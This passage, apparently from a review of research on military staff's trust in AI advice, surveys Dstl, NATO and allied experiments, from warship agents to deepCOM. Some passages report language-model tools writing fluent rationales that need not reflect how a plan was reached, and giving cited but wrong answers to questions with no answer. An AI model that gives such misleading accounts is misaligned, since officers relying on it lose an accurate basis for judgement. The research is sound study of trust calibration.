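Mercado's participants did not slow down when the display showed more information, but they had only one job and received missions one at a time. An officer in a headquarters reads explanations between phone calls. If a tool makes twenty recommendations an hour and each rationale takes thirty seconds to read, reading them all takes ten minutes of every hour. Staff who don't have that time will skip the rationales, most likely when they are busiest.

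Explanations can also persuade people of things that are false. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) reports experiments in which volunteers classified reviews and answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI system. Adding explanations made people more likely to accept the system's answer whether it was right or wrong. The tasks were civilian and the participants were not officers, but the mechanism seems general, since giving a reason makes an answer look considered. Explanations may have helped in the Army's experiments because participants had independent information they could use to spot the agent's mistakes. A major who has no patrol report about the bridge can only judge whether the reasoning reads well. The problem has grown since group 247 finished, because a planning tool built on a language model can write a fluent rationale for any plan, and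 the rationale need not describe how the software arrived at the plan.

*How transparency modulates trust in artificial intelligence* (Zerilli, Bhatt and Weller, 2022) places outright refusal of an algorithm and complacency about it at opposite ends of a spectrum. The review suggests that showing a system's confidence and past performance, or changing who does which task, may keep users more vigilant than explanations do. If so, policy management and displaying a track record ("right in seven of the last ten crossings") deserve as much attention as the reasoning displays, which have been tested in more experiments.

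### Displaced transparency

Chris Miller, an American human factors researcher who worked on plays with Parasuraman, has proposed a way round the time problem. He accepts that transparency is valuable but says it is often impossible when people most need it. Organisations usually introduce automation so that one person can do more in the same time, and reading an explanation uses up some of the time saved. In deep space, or when an enemy is jamming communications, the explanation may not arrive.

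Miller proposes moving transparency to before and after the operation, when people can use it. Beforehand, the staff can study how the planning tool weighs cover against distance, try it on old problems and agree what it will do in foreseeable cases. During the operation, a short signal such as "play three" is then enough, because everybody has already discussed what it means. Afterwards, the cell can use the log to learn why the drone left the bridge, which should correct the cell's trust before the next operation.

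The idea gives policy management a better justification than saving the operator's time, since writing a policy forces the staff to learn what the software does. It has some support from research on human teams. Elliot Entin and Daniel Serfaty (1999) trained naval officers to coordinate with less discussion under stress by relying on a shared understanding of the task and of one another's work, and the trained teams outperformed a control group. It is uncertain whether this carries over to software. A colleague will probably behave in the operation as they did in rehearsal, but a machine-learning system may respond very differently to a scene that is only slightly unfamiliar. A software update between the rehearsal and the operation would also make the rehearsal a poor guide. Miller's proposal is a design argument, and it cannot be tested in a single session because its effect should appear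 across training, operation and review.

### Authority that follows a formula

A policy written the evening before cannot take account of what person and software learn during the night. Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, propose a model in which both keep learning from each other and the software's authority rises or falls continuously. Clara Maathuis works at the Open University of the Netherlands and Kasper Cools at the Belgian Royal Military Academy. The model consists of linked equations, and the one for authority is the easiest to follow:

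rate of change of authority = 0.45 × trust + 0.35 × shared awareness − 0.25 × uncertainty

Shared awareness is how closely the person's picture of the situation matches the software's. The numbers are the weights in the worked case, a planned cyberattack that would shut down an enemy air-defence network in a coastal city for an hour. An operator and an AI system have one hour to judge proportionality, the legal test that weighs expected harm to civilians against expected military advantage. The attack could also disable hospital data links and harbour traffic control.

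In the simulation, both sides learn during the first half-hour and the software's authority rises cautiously. Trust then collapses faster than the oversight mechanism can reduce that authority in an orderly way, and authority drops sharply. The proportionality score is positive for only 44 per cent of the hour, which fails the model's legal criterion, so the strike has to wait.

Maathuis and Cools call the model effective in this setting, but no people took part, and the outcome follows from the equations and starting values. Some of the equations look doubtful. The case starts with trust at 0.40, shared awareness at 0.25 and uncertainty at 0.35, so authority begins to rise at a rate of 0.18. If uncertainty jumped to 1 while trust and awareness stayed the same, authority would still rise slowly, at a rate of 0.0175. The stated rule is that authority must fall whenever uncertainty spikes,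 but under this equation it falls only if trust or awareness has also dropped, unless another part of the model lowers it.

As printed, the workload equation subtracts more when people do more of the work by hand, so handing tasks to the software makes workload grow faster, although the text says this relieves workload. The model also makes military advantage depend partly on the software's authority, so withdrawing authority makes the strike look less worthwhile. But the advantage of disabling an air-defence network does not depend on how much of the analysis a machine did.

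Such faults can be repaired, but it is less clear whether mutual learning improves decisions at all. In the closest experiment that Maathuis and Cools cite, a simulated urban search-and-rescue task, structured co-learning gave people a better understanding of their robot partner, but the teams did not necessarily perform better.

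## What has the UK's defence laboratory found about trust in AI advice?

Since 2018 Dstl has run or funded at least four projects on people's trust in AI advice. Two have produced public results about trust, one from a small group of naval officers and the other from ten employees of a technology consultancy. For a third, only the plan is public. Dstl has described the fourth, a trial from October 2025, without giving any findings.

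### Trust before any experience

Fiona Butcher, a Dstl researcher, proposed the Initial Trust in AI Model in a 2018 paper. It concerns an officer's trust in a new tool before they have any experience of it. That trust has to be based on something other than the tool's performance, such as its reputation.

Butcher adapted the theory of planned behaviour, which the psychologist Icek Ajzen developed in the 1980s to explain when people act on their attitudes. In this theory, a person's intention to do something depends on their attitude to it, whether people who matter to them would approve, and how far they feel able to do it. For an officer with a new planning tool, these factors might be whether using it seems sensible, what the commander would think, and whether the officer has been trained to use it.

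Butcher planned to test the model in an online experiment with about 300 students of the Advanced Command and Staff Course, which prepares mid-career officers for senior staff posts. She would randomly vary an AI tool's reputation between participants and test five hypotheses set out in advance. If one group trusted the same tool more than another group did, its reputation would have changed their trust without any change in its reliability.

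A sample of 300 is large for this field. If every student took part and Butcher split them into two equal groups, she would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a third of a standard deviation, which is fairly small. If only half took part, the difference would have to be nearly half a standard deviation for her to have the same chance of detecting it. The students would also have been suitable participants, since many were about to join the staffs that such tools are meant to help.

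The scenario was less suitable because the tool would have advised on recruitment. A personnel officer can reread a recommended candidate's application and usually take another day to decide, and no enemy is feeding the software false data. If reputation affects recruitment decisions, a similar effect in a planning cell is plausible, but its size could be quite different under time pressure.

Dstl does not appear to have published any results, and it is unclear whether the experiment took place. The model is therefore still a proposal, but the experiment is one of the best designed in this literature, and another laboratory could run it cheaply.

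Dstl also worked on how people could quickly adjust their trust in a system once they start using it. *Achieving Rapid Trust of Adaptable Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a paper from the British and American research alliance DAIS, lists Dstl, the US Army Research Laboratory, IBM, Cardiff University and the University of California, Los Angeles among the organisations involved. It proposes that AI should be interpretable and signal its own uncertainty, so that new users can tell when to be careful. The paper sets out high-level requirements and a framework for designing and testing military AI, but does not measure users' trust.

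### Several agents advising a warship

Intelligent Ship was the largest of these projects and had ended by 2024. Dstl wanted to know what happens when several AI agents advise a warship's command team and exchange information. Andrew Tate, a Dstl engineer, co-wrote the main public accounts. Cooke and Tate (2023), in *Intelligent Ship Phase 2*, describe ten agents, mostly from industry, connected to a threat-assessment system Dstl had already funded. One agent compared courses of action and raised an alert when events departed from the plan. Others managed the ship's power and propulsion, planned safe navigation, predicted the enemy's next move or set priorities for repairing damage.

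The threat-assessment system evaluated whether aircraft, ships or submarines were dangerous and recommended a response. Depending on the system's mode, an officer could accept or veto the recommendation, which is similar to the choice between levels 4a and 4b in the PACT scheme.

Serving Royal Navy officers who advise Dstl played the commanding officer, air-warfare officer, principal warfare officer, officer of the watch and marine engineering officer. Each used one to three agents. In the scenario, a hostile power was blockading a strait, represented by the English Channel, and the ship went ahead of a carrier group to gather information. In episodes of about half an hour, the officers planned their entry, crossed the strait, responded to enemy probes, defended the ship against air attack and dealt with damage.

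The last of four evaluation events compared two ways of using the agents. In the stand-alone runs the officers consulted their own agents and controlled what passed between them. In the networked runs the agents exchanged data directly and gave the team joint advice. After each episode the officers answered standard questionnaires on workload, situation awareness and trust.

Tate, Purvis and colleagues report in *The UK's Intelligent Ship project* that networking the agents made the officers feel less rushed and may have reduced their mental effort, mainly in air defence and damage control, the fastest parts of the scenario. In the slower planning, transit and probing episodes, networking appeared to reduce both situation awareness and trust.

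The drop in situation awareness has a plausible cause. Officers who work up a plan themselves learn why the ship is on a given course and what could go wrong, and they miss some of this when the agents do the work. But Cooke and Tate call their results only indicative, and there are several reasons to be cautious:

- The final event consisted of five runs with a few officers, who never swapped roles. Neither account gives the scores.
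- The analysis covered six components of workload and six of trust, plus situation awareness. If networking affected none of those twelve components and they varied independently, the chance that at least one would pass the usual 5 per cent test is 46 per cent. One person's answers tend to rise and fall together, so the true figure is probably lower, but it is not negligible.
- The developers trained the officers and supported the runs, which could have made some answers more polite.

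Cooke and Tate also give the order of the runs inconsistently. Their description of the method puts the stand-alone runs first, but their discussion of the results puts the networked runs first. Either way, practice could explain one of the two main results. If the networked runs came first, the officers were less practised during them, which could explain their lower awareness and trust. If the networked runs came second, practice could explain why the officers felt less rushed in them. A second team taking the runs in the opposite order would have helped to separate the effects of practice and networking.

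The accounts also differ on which measure fell. Cooke and Tate report a fall in "propensity to trust", which the questionnaire measures with general statements such as "Automated systems generally work well". Tate and colleagues report a fall in trust in the system, which the questionnaire measures separately with "I trust the system" and "I can rely on the system". A general attitude to machines should hardly change between two sets of episodes. The officers may have been thinking of these particular agents when they answered the general statements, or the difference may be noise.

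Missing status information may also have lowered trust. In the first two events the officers kept asking one another aloud whether the system was doing what they had told it to, because many automated processes gave little confirmation. The developers built a dashboard to show this and give the officers confidence in the system. They installed it for the final event, but the servers could not run it alongside the agents, so the officers worked without it. Tate and Cooke, in *Human Autonomy Teaming in Naval C2*, add that not knowing whether an agent had failed to find a course of action or was still calculating affected officers' trust and situation awareness. This uncertainty is easy to fix, and it probably matters as much in a planning cell as on a ship.

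The project did not compare the agents with the Navy's existing systems. The officers had years of practice on those and very little on the agents, so the researchers expected such a comparison to measure inexperience. That was reasonable, but it leaves open whether the team would have fought the ship better with the agents or without them. The accounts also don't report whether the officers accepted good recommendations and refused bad ones, so the fall in trust could mean that their trust had become better calibrated. Cooke and Tate recommend forcing key components to fail in later trials, which would help to show how well officers' trust is calibrated.

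Predictable behaviour usually helps people to trust a machine, but it can also make a ship easier to attack. The project used its enemy-prediction agent on its own ship to test how well an opponent could predict changes of course by observing the ship from outside. The agent was right between 50 and 90 per cent of the time, depending on how precise the prediction had to be. Cooke and Tate note that the ship was following collision-avoidance rules, which a captain might ignore in war.

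The Ministry of Defence's innovation office, DASA, offered funding for the third phase in *£1.7 million available for Intelligent Ship*. This phase concentrated on air defence and on conflicts between agents. For example, the navigation agent might recommend turning away from a merchant ship while the threat agent recommends keeping its own ship side-on to give a weapon a clear line of fire, and damage has left too little power for a fast turn. An arbitrator agent then has to choose a course. The project had already tested an arbitrator that used reinforcement learning, in which software improves through rewards for good outcomes. In the third phase, the researchers also considered written rules, optimisation and Bayesian methods, and weighed how fast each was and how well it could explain its choice.

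Arbitration saves the officer from comparing several answers, but an officer who sees only the arbitrator's choice may not know that the agents disagreed, and disagreement is a useful warning. Tate and Cooke also propose a "HAT manager", an agent that would divide the work and help people to match their trust to the evidence, but they report no trial of it. They also say the project's experiments had not used realistic data, so they know little about how poor data would affect the system or the people using it.

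### A command game with two AI assistants

Dstl paid the firm Cambridge Consultants to study AI advice in the computer game StarCraft II as part of its Machine Speed Command and Control project, which ran from 2021 to 2024. Players build bases and armies but see the map only near their own units. *AI techniques in Gaming for C2*, by Sanchez Hernandez, Connolly and colleagues, describes two assistants for players. One estimates where hidden enemy units are, and the other classifies the opponent's strategy as one of seven types, such as an early all-out attack or a defensive game.

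Ten people then judged three versions of the display. One gave the prediction without an explanation, one explained it with graphics, and one explained it in text. The participants watched five short video clips with each version, in random order, then rated usability and trust. They were internal employees, according to Sanchez in *Human augmentation by AI agents in C2*. All had played real-time strategy games, but the study did not test military staff.

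Participants trusted both versions with explanations more than the plain one. The graphical version kept average trust ratings above 3 out of 5 throughout. Ratings of the plain version's reliability fell steadily to 2.1 in the fourth clip, where the software switched between two strategies, each with around 50 per cent confidence. Without an explanation, participants probably saw the switching as a fault, although an even split can be a fair estimate when the evidence supports both strategies.

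The researchers also asked participants to rate their trust in the model from 1 to 5, told them that it had been about 88 per cent or 68 per cent accurate during the game, and asked for the rating again. The figure made no significant difference to the ratings. Ten people are too few to rule out a small effect, but participants said in interviews that their trust came from using the software and seeing whether its predictions were useful. This suggests that giving people a single accuracy figure will do little to correct misplaced trust.

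The participants watched clips and made no decisions in the game, so the study measured their attitudes, not whether they would rely on the predictions. It also did not check whether they trusted correct predictions more than wrong ones. IBTimes UK's *DSTL researches AI and its potential to reshape military C2 operations* quotes Stephen Helsdon, Dstl's technical lead for the project, as saying that explaining the predictions meant trust "is advanced to a higher level". The ratings suggest the same, but that trust was not warranted under realistic conditions.

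The classifier was right 57 per cent of the time across the test games, and a simplified version, built to be easier to explain, was right 53 per cent of the time. Both reached 81 per cent after ten minutes of play. But those figures depended on complete information about the opponent, which no player has. When Sanchez Hernandez and colleagues replaced the true information with the other assistant's estimates, the simplified classifier predicted an all-out attack in every game. Its F1 score, which combines how many cases it finds with how often it is right and runs from 0 to 1, fell from 0.49 to 0.015. Adjusting the estimates raised the score only to 0.065, and the researchers suggested retraining the classifier on estimated data.

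The explanation method calculates how much each piece of information pushed the classifier towards its answer, and works just as well when the answer is wrong. A player would have received an explanation for each mistaken warning of an all-out attack, and that explanation could have correctly described how the software reached the warning. Users therefore need to know where the inputs came from as well as how the software weighed them.

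Participants wanted the software to give them extra information, not to tell them what to do. The expert players wanted to see all the possible strategies, including unlikely ones, because they expected opponents to deceive them. This is useful advice for designing a headquarters display, although it is the opinion of game players.

Another study from the same Dstl project was closer to real planning. In *A challenging case for Artificial Intelligence*, Turner, Leggatt and colleagues had two former military planners work on the 1943 Allied invasion of Sicily with help from AI agents. One agent used a language model to list the parties with an interest in an issue and how they might react, and it showed the documents behind each answer. An answer took 10 to 15 minutes, and members of the research team imitated some functions that were not yet ready. The planners also belonged to the research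 team, so their judgement of the benefits is expert opinion from people with a stake in the result. The language model, Falcon 40B, is several generations old, so its speed and quality are a poor guide to those of current tools.

Turner and colleagues argue that accuracy is generally the wrong measure for planning at this level, because a plan has no single correct answer. They would instead judge the AI by whether it helps planners think. That is a sensible test for a list of interested parties, which a planner can read and question. But parts of a plan do have right answers, such as whether a bridge can carry a tank, and an AI that helps planners think about politics may still get these wrong.

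### The medic who was software

In October 2025 Dstl and DARPA ran trials at Merville Barracks in Colchester and at Brize Norton in Oxfordshire, using methods from DARPA's In the Moment programme. They tested whether people are more willing to hand decisions to a person or system that shares their priorities. The decisions were about triage, the order in which a medic treats many casualties. According to Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, from March 2026, the researchers chose dilemmas without a correct answer, including whether to treat an attacker before a victim and whether to favour a casualty from one's own kind of unit when the injuries are comparable.

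The researchers measured each participant's priorities in scenarios at a desk and later in virtual reality. An AI then imitated the thinking of a lead medic whose priorities did or did not match the participant's. Participants reviewed the medic's responses and decided whether they would trust the medic enough to delegate. They learned that the medic was an AI only after the exercise.

People often judge the same advice differently depending on whether they think it comes from a person or a machine. If the participants had known about the AI, they could have refused to delegate either because they disagreed with the medic's priorities or because they did not want a machine deciding who gets treated. Because the AI was hidden, every participant believed the same thing about the source, so a difference between the matched and unmatched medics could only come from the priorities.

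For the same reason, the trial cannot show whether soldiers would delegate to a medic they knew was an AI, which is the choice they would face in service. Software cannot answer for a decision as a human medic can, so the trial may overstate soldiers' willingness to delegate in the field. Researchers could measure both effects by telling half the participants that the medic was an AI and half that it was a person, whatever its priorities.

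Shared priorities are also an odd basis for calibrating trust. Medics can reasonably expect no surprises from an AI that decides as they would, but if their priorities are bad, the AI will repeat them. The First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to decide the order of treatment, so an AI that copied a medic's preference for their own side could lead the medic to break the law.

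So far, Dstl's public account of the completed trial describes a clear design but reports no findings. It doesn't give the number of participants, how often they delegated, or how the matched and unmatched medics compared. Dstl expects that more confidence in delegating could mean faster treatment for large groups of casualties, and it plans to use the analysis in its research on human-AI teaming.

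### Public attitudes

Lee Hadlington and colleagues (2023) developed a questionnaire on attitudes to AI in defence with 1,590 participants, far more than took part in the ship and game studies. The questionnaire is useful for learning how voters or potential recruits feel about military AI. It does not measure officers' trust, because the participants were not staff using a tool, and someone may approve of military AI in general but still doubt a particular recommendation.

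## What have other allies' experiments and NATO exercises found?

NATO has tested a prototype AI decision-support tool called ANTICIPE in one of its headquarters exercises. It helps staff track the commander's critical information requirements, the few facts a commander wants to hear immediately because a decision depends on them. For the brigade's river crossing, one such fact might be whether the northern bridge can still carry tanks.

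Gilles Desclaux, a retired French general, breaks each requirement down into triggers and cues in *AI in support of complex decision-making* (2019). For the bridge, the trigger would be damage that lowers the weight it can carry, and the cues might include a patrol report or a drone picture of enemy engineers on the bank. Staff officers usually find such cues by reading incoming messages. ANTICIPE extracts and processes the information automatically, according to the NATO Science & Technology Organization's *2024 NATO STO Highlights*. Desclaux presents ANTICIPE as one of several aids for a headquarters, alongside a wargaming assistant and a tool for analysing the enemy's behaviour.

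### ANTICIPE in a headquarters exercise

Two STO research groups worked with the prototype. IST-157 planned to test it in the Steadfast Jupiter-Jaguar exercise in 2020, according to NATO C2COE's *Human in the loop Considerations for Artificial Intelligence C2* (2020). Its successor, IST-192, planned a trial in Steadfast Jupiter 2023. The aim was to learn how the tool affects command decisions and the handling of critical information, according to the trial's fact sheet, NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Human Considerations in Artificial Intelligence for Command and Control* (2023). The fact sheet also lists "high velocity Decision-Making" as something the tool allows, although this was one of the things the trial should have tested.

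The STO describes ANTICIPE as the first AI tool for assisted decision-making tried in an Article 5 exercise, one that rehearses the defence of a NATO member under attack. The researchers analysed situation awareness, teaming, trust in autonomy and the operators' mental workload. The STO concluded that the prototype showed how such a tool can improve the handling of critical information and so speed up decisions. Its summary includes no trust scores, number of users or comparison with staff who worked without the tool. The STO calls the users "operators" but does not specify whether they were headquarters officers or members of the research team. It said a more detailed technical report would follow.

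Even with full scores, such an exercise could show only a little about trust. A headquarters goes through the scenario once, and no second headquarters does so without the tool for comparison. A faster decision may be a better one, or it may mean that the staff stopped checking the tool's output. Trust, as Lee and See define it, matters when a person has something to lose, but officers in a training exercise lose nothing serious if the software is wrong.

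The number of alerts is also small. If an exercise produced twelve alerts, a tool whose alerts are wrong one time in five would still get them all right about one time in fifteen, and staff who saw ANTICIPE do this would reasonably come to trust it. Missed alerts would be even harder to notice than wrong ones.

The software's misses are easier to measure in exercises than in real operations because the organisers write many of the incidents in advance and feed them to the headquarters as reports. They know when each cue arrived, so they could count how many the software missed and how many of those the staff caught. They still wouldn't know whether the commander's final decision was the best one.

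An earlier trial in Germany allowed a more direct comparison between an AI agent and human planners. Before the air exercise Kalkar Sky in February 2022, developers trained the agent on thousands of scenarios in which aircraft with different roles attack together. During the exercise, the agent gave the air commander a course of action built from the same data the human planners had, according to *Navigating the Realm of Artificial Intelligence in AirC2* by the Joint Air Power Competence Centre (JAPCC), a NATO-accredited body in Kalkar. This first version of the agent attacked only known targets and ignored darkness and weather.

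Both plans used the same data, so any difference between them came from the planning. Researchers could test trust in the software by asking one group of officers to choose between the plans without knowing which came from the software, and asking another group who do know. If the second group chose differently, the difference would measure their attitude to the software separately from the quality of its plan.

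### Pilots who direct unmanned aircraft

Germany's most sustained experimental work has been in flight simulators. At the University of the Bundeswehr Munich, which educates German officers, Axel Schulte's group studies crews who fly their own aircraft while also directing unmanned ones. Fabian Schmitt, a member of the group, wrote the best-rated paper at the Southsea symposium. His work was on a planning assistant for a helicopter commander, in which both the pilot and the software can add to or change the mission plan.

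The group later let expert pilots in a fast-jet simulator delegate tasks, in more or less detail, to one unmanned aircraft or a team. Delegating to a team was faster and reduced the scope for error, though in some situations the pilots needed more detailed control. The pilots reported a high level of trust in the aircraft and swarms. This is encouraging for the interface, but it is weak evidence that their trust was well calibrated, because a simulated swarm does what its programmers intended.

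In a different design from Munich, the pilot makes the plan and the software criticises it, reversing the usual order of advice. In four simulator studies, German Air Force pilots tested this critic and several ways of delegating tasks, including touchscreen gestures, voice commands and looking at a target while pressing a button. The results supported the concept as a way of guiding several unmanned aircraft.

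A critic may also reduce automation bias, because the major has already studied the northern bridge and has an opinion to compare with the software's. A major who starts from the software's ranking may never form one. Using a critic takes more time, since somebody has to make the plan first. Like the US Navy's plan monitor, a critic may also raise no objection only because it has missed a flaw.

Roth and Schulte (2022), in *Experimental Evaluation of Mission-Planning Support in Multi-User Manned-Unmanned Teaming Applications*, studied a situation closer to that in a headquarters. Their design lets other users request help from unmanned aircraft that belong to one crew. A planning agent works out how a request could fit into the mission and evaluates the options, and the crew decides. Military pilots used it in a helicopter simulator. In the brigade, a battalion might ask for the drone over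 the northern bridge, and the planning cell would see what it would give up by lending it. The cell then has to trust the agent's estimate, and if the request is refused, the battalion has to accept a decision that it may suspect came from software.

In *Transparency of Automated Combat Classification* (2014), Tove Helldin and other Swedish researchers had fighter pilots identify objects from sensor data under three conditions. The first gave pilots only text about the object, the second added the software's suggested classification, and the third also showed the sensor values behind that suggestion, with their uncertainty, as a graphic. Pilots made the most correct decisions and gave the highest trust ratings with the full display. However, they took longer when they had the suggested classification, with or without the graphic, than with text alone, and they reported slightly more workload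 with the full display.

The American volunteers in Mercado's transparency experiment were no slower when their display showed more information. The Swedish result suggests that this may not hold for pilots with a demanding identification task, and a delay of a few seconds matters more in a cockpit than in a planning cell. The pilots were equally confident in their decisions with each display, although their accuracy differed.

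### A machine that apologises

Some researchers at the Dutch institute TNO have treated the machine as a social partner and asked how it should behave after a mistake. In *Trust repair in human-agent teams* (2021), Esther Kox, José Kerstholt and colleagues had volunteers carry out a mission in an environment like a shooting game, with an artificial team member that warned them of danger. At one point the agent failed to detect an approaching enemy. It then explained the failure, expressed regret, did both or did neither.

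Trust fell after the failure and recovered significantly only when the agent expressed regret. Adding an explanation strengthened the recovery. The finding is plausible, and the design is sound because the failure was the same for everyone and only the agent's response differed. But the finding is worrying as a guide for designers, because expressing regret neither makes the software less likely to miss the next enemy nor tells the user when the fault might occur again. An explanation can tell the user when to expect the fault, for instance if the agent cannot hear footsteps over engine noise.

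Kox and Kerstholt followed this up with Lena Siegling in *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams* (2022). They ran the same online house search with a civilian group and a military group. An agent advised the participants, sometimes stating how uncertain it was, and gave wrong advice halfway through. Both groups trusted the agent more when it stated its uncertainty. In the civilian group, trust fell less if the wrong advice had come with a statement of uncertainty, and it recovered better after an apology. Neither effect appeared in the military group.

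This is one of the few studies that ran the same test on soldiers and civilians, and it gives reason for caution about findings from students and volunteers. The soldiers may have judged the agent more by results than by manners, or their group may have been too small or too varied to show the effects. Both groups responded to stated uncertainty, so stating it is the better candidate for a military design, provided the stated uncertainty matches how often the software is wrong.

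### Canada, Australia and Norway

A Canadian experiment tested whether people use software more sensibly when they know how reliable it is. In *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System* (2009), Lu Wang, Greg Jamieson and Justin Hollands, who worked at DRDC, gave volunteers an aid for telling friend from enemy in simulated combat. Users could be fairly sure of the aid when it identified a soldier as friendly, but "unknown" could mean either an enemy or a friend whose equipment had not replied. The researchers varied how often "unknown" meant an enemy and told only half the volunteers the rate. The informed volunteers were better at adjusting their readiness to shoot to the aid's reliability.

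Dstl's StarCraft study, in which an accuracy figure made no significant difference to trust ratings, does not contradict this. Wang and colleagues gave people an accuracy figure for one signal and measured what they did, whereas the British participants saw one figure for the whole model and rated their trust. For the planning cell, a figure such as "the bridge assessment is right in nine cases out of ten" is probably more useful than one for the whole tool.

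DRDC's other main contribution is IMPACTS, a checklist by Ming Hou and colleagues. They proposed that a trustworthy system should do well on intention, measurability, performance, adaptivity, communication, transparency and security. Designers can use the checklist to look for gaps, but it has no rule for trading one quality against another, and whether it is complete is a matter of expert judgement.

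*Trusted Human-Autonomy Teaming in Teleoperations* (2019), from Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, describes a project that aimed to help one operator work with several autonomous systems gathering intelligence on land. Software would track the operator's performance and signs of trust in real time and use them to divide tasks between the person and the machines. The project description sets out a plan and reports no results.

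Automatic adjustment of this kind needs an independent measure of the drone's performance, as well as signs of the operator's trust, to select the right response. If an operator seems to trust a drone less than before, the operator may be tired or may have noticed that its camera is faulty. A controller that measures only trust might respond the same way in both cases, either by giving the drone simpler tasks or by trying to restore the operator's confidence.

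Michael Mayer of FFI, Norway's defence research establishment, argues from existing literature, without an experiment of his own, that the problems of calibrating trust in joint operations differ across software that combines and analyses data, autonomous vehicles and weapons, and software that supports decisions. The distinction is useful when reading the experiments. A drone's wrong turn is visible on a map, but if software counts two reports of one tank company as two companies, the error may carry into every later assessment in the headquarters, where the people who trust those assessments have not used the faulty software directly.

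### Soldiers with a language model

Almost all of these studies concern software that classifies, plans or steers, but the software now reaching staffs is more often built on large language models, which generate text. The strongest allied experiment with such a tool in staff work is German. In *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*, Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 30 soldiers from a master's programme in intelligence to work with or without the AI functions of a tool called deepCOM. They excluded one soldier for technical reasons, which left 14 with AI and 15 without. One of the researchers worked for Aleph Alpha, a German AI company.

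The soldiers had to brief a military leader on the poison gas attack at Khan Shaykhun in Syria in April 2017, using 50 news articles. A third of the articles were directly useful, a third mentioned the attack only in passing, and a third were about something else, although all contained the words "Syria" and "poison gas". The AI group could ask questions in ordinary German and get answers with sources, and also had automatic summaries and labels for people, places and organisations. The other group had a keyword search and saw the first words of each paragraph.

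Each soldier had 25 minutes to answer factual questions, citing at least one source for each, and five minutes to rate how likely certain statements were. To set a standard, seven experienced military intelligence experts did the same work without AI or a time limit, taking 3 hours and 49 minutes on average. Expert judgement is probably a good enough standard for factual points such as the number of casualties.

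The AI group's average overall score was more than six and a half points higher, and the group did better on 20 of the 21 questions. The clear gains were on questions with short factual answers. The AI group did not do significantly better on questions that needed a longer argument from conflicting sources. Its probability ratings were closer to the experts' overall, but it was no more confident than the group without AI.

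The experts' confidence averaged 2.38 and the soldiers' 2.02 on a three-step scale from NATO's intelligence doctrine. Nitzl and colleagues found this surprising, since better work might be expected to bring more confidence. But the experts had good reason to be more confident after reading for almost four hours, and the soldiers knew that they had not seen everything. The soldiers rated their confidence in their own judgements given the quality of the information, so the scale did not measure trust in deepCOM.

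With groups of 14 and 15, the study had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about one standard deviation, which is a large effect, and a lower chance of detecting anything smaller. The AI could therefore have changed the soldiers' confidence moderately without the test showing it. The evidence for the researchers' suggestion that AI saves time is weaker still. They compared the soldiers' thirty minutes with the experts' four hours, but the soldiers were stopped by a timer at thirty minutes, and the experts were producing the answers against which the soldiers were marked.

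### Two questions with no answer

Nitzl and colleagues included two trick questions. One asked which other nations were involved in the American air strike that followed the gas attack, when none had been. The other asked for signs of a conventional explosion without a release of poison gas, though the sources contained none. The AI search answered both incorrectly because it always found some passage that seemed to fit.

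The two trick questions are the most valuable in the study for research on trust, because the AI gave bad advice on them and the researchers knew the correct answers. The group with AI scored better than the group without it on all questions but one, so it must have done better on at least one of the trick questions despite the bad advice. Some soldiers may have checked the cited source and rejected the AI's answer, or the group without AI may have had more trouble finding the relevant articles in time. Readers cannot tell from average scores which explanation is correct. Counting how many soldiers received the wrong answer, opened the source and changed their minds would have measured reliance directly.

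Three soldiers did adjust how they used the tool. They had planned to find relevant articles through its automatic labels, but gave up after the software made obvious errors, such as marking people as places. They kept using the search, whose errors appeared in fluent sentences with references.

Newer models are probably better at recognising when a set of documents does not contain an answer, so the tools a staff would buy now may do better on the trick questions than this version of deepCOM did. The question of what soldiers do when a cited answer is wrong applies to any version.

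### Language models in NATO exercises

In 2025 and 2026, NATO bodies tried language models in several exercises and wargames, with different aims. None of the public accounts reports a measurement of trust.

- In September 2025, a NATO-accredited centre for mountain warfare and an STO task group ran a wargame in Slovenia to explore how language models could support decisions in mountain operations. Mountain Warfare Centre of Excellence's *Multidomain Operations Wargame Supported by Generative AI* names BortChat among the models.
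- In Steadfast Duel 2025, Allied Command Transformation operated a digital command-and-control system that included language models, according to NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *Integration in Motion*.
- The cyber exercise Crossed Swords 2025 tried AI as decision support with about 240 participants from 40 nations and two cyber headquarters. Dall and Hladky (2025), in *Exercise Crossed Swords*, describe the experiment; both worked on it at NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn.

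The Joint Warfare Centre, NATO's training centre in Stavanger, Norway, held a wargame called Frontlines of Rasputitsa on 28 November 2025. Its staff tested language models as referee, player's assistant, commander of one side and scenario writer. The centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025) describes the wargame, including what went wrong and what went right.

The designers ran the game in three phases. In the first, the AI played the whole game alone and told a coherent story but made critical procedural errors. In the second, people played with it, and it explained the rules well but applied them inaccurately. For the third, the designers gave it the rules in a more structured format, and it followed them much better.

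It is hard to know how much to trust a model that tells a good story while breaking the rules. A player who had just received a clear explanation of the movement rules had reason to expect the next movement ruling to be right, but in the second phase that expectation would often have been wrong. After the improvement in the third phase, players who had learned to distrust the rulings would have been too suspicious of the new version unless somebody told them what had changed.

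The Centre did not report how often players accepted wrong rulings, although a wargame is unusually well suited to measuring this. Players make dozens of moves in a day, and a referee can check each ruling against the written rules. Whether the software applied a rule correctly is therefore much easier to judge than the quality of a brigade's plan.

Most NATO staff may first form an opinion of language models through routine office work. NATO Allied Command Transformation has developed AI FELIX, a digital assistant first used in the office that handles formal incoming letters at its headquarters. Officers there log each letter and tag it with key details, and they can spot the assistant's tagging errors by reading the letter. Months of correct tags would justify trust in its tagging, but they would be weak evidence that it could accurately summarise an enemy's intentions. A commander who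 hears that the assistant has been reliable may not ask which tasks it was reliable at.

The Joint Warfare Centre also uses AI to help organise exercises. Its commander, General von Butler, described this use as still in its infancy, according to NTSA, an American association for training and simulation. He expects AI to sharply reduce the number of people needed to write scenarios and assess results, which can be 200 to 250 for one large exercise. Some of those people would be well placed to observe how staff use AI, so having fewer of them could make trust harder to study in the most realistic exercises.

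### Do the older findings carry over?

NATO researchers discussed generative AI at a specialists' meeting, IST-HFM-225, in Wachtberg, near Bonn, in March 2025. Messier 42, one of the companies that presented there, published its own account, *Rethinking Trust* (2025). *Rethinking Trust* focuses on secure deployment, which means keeping military workloads separate and protecting the chain of command from tampering. Security affects how trustworthy a system is, but an officer can still believe a false sentence written by a secure assistant.

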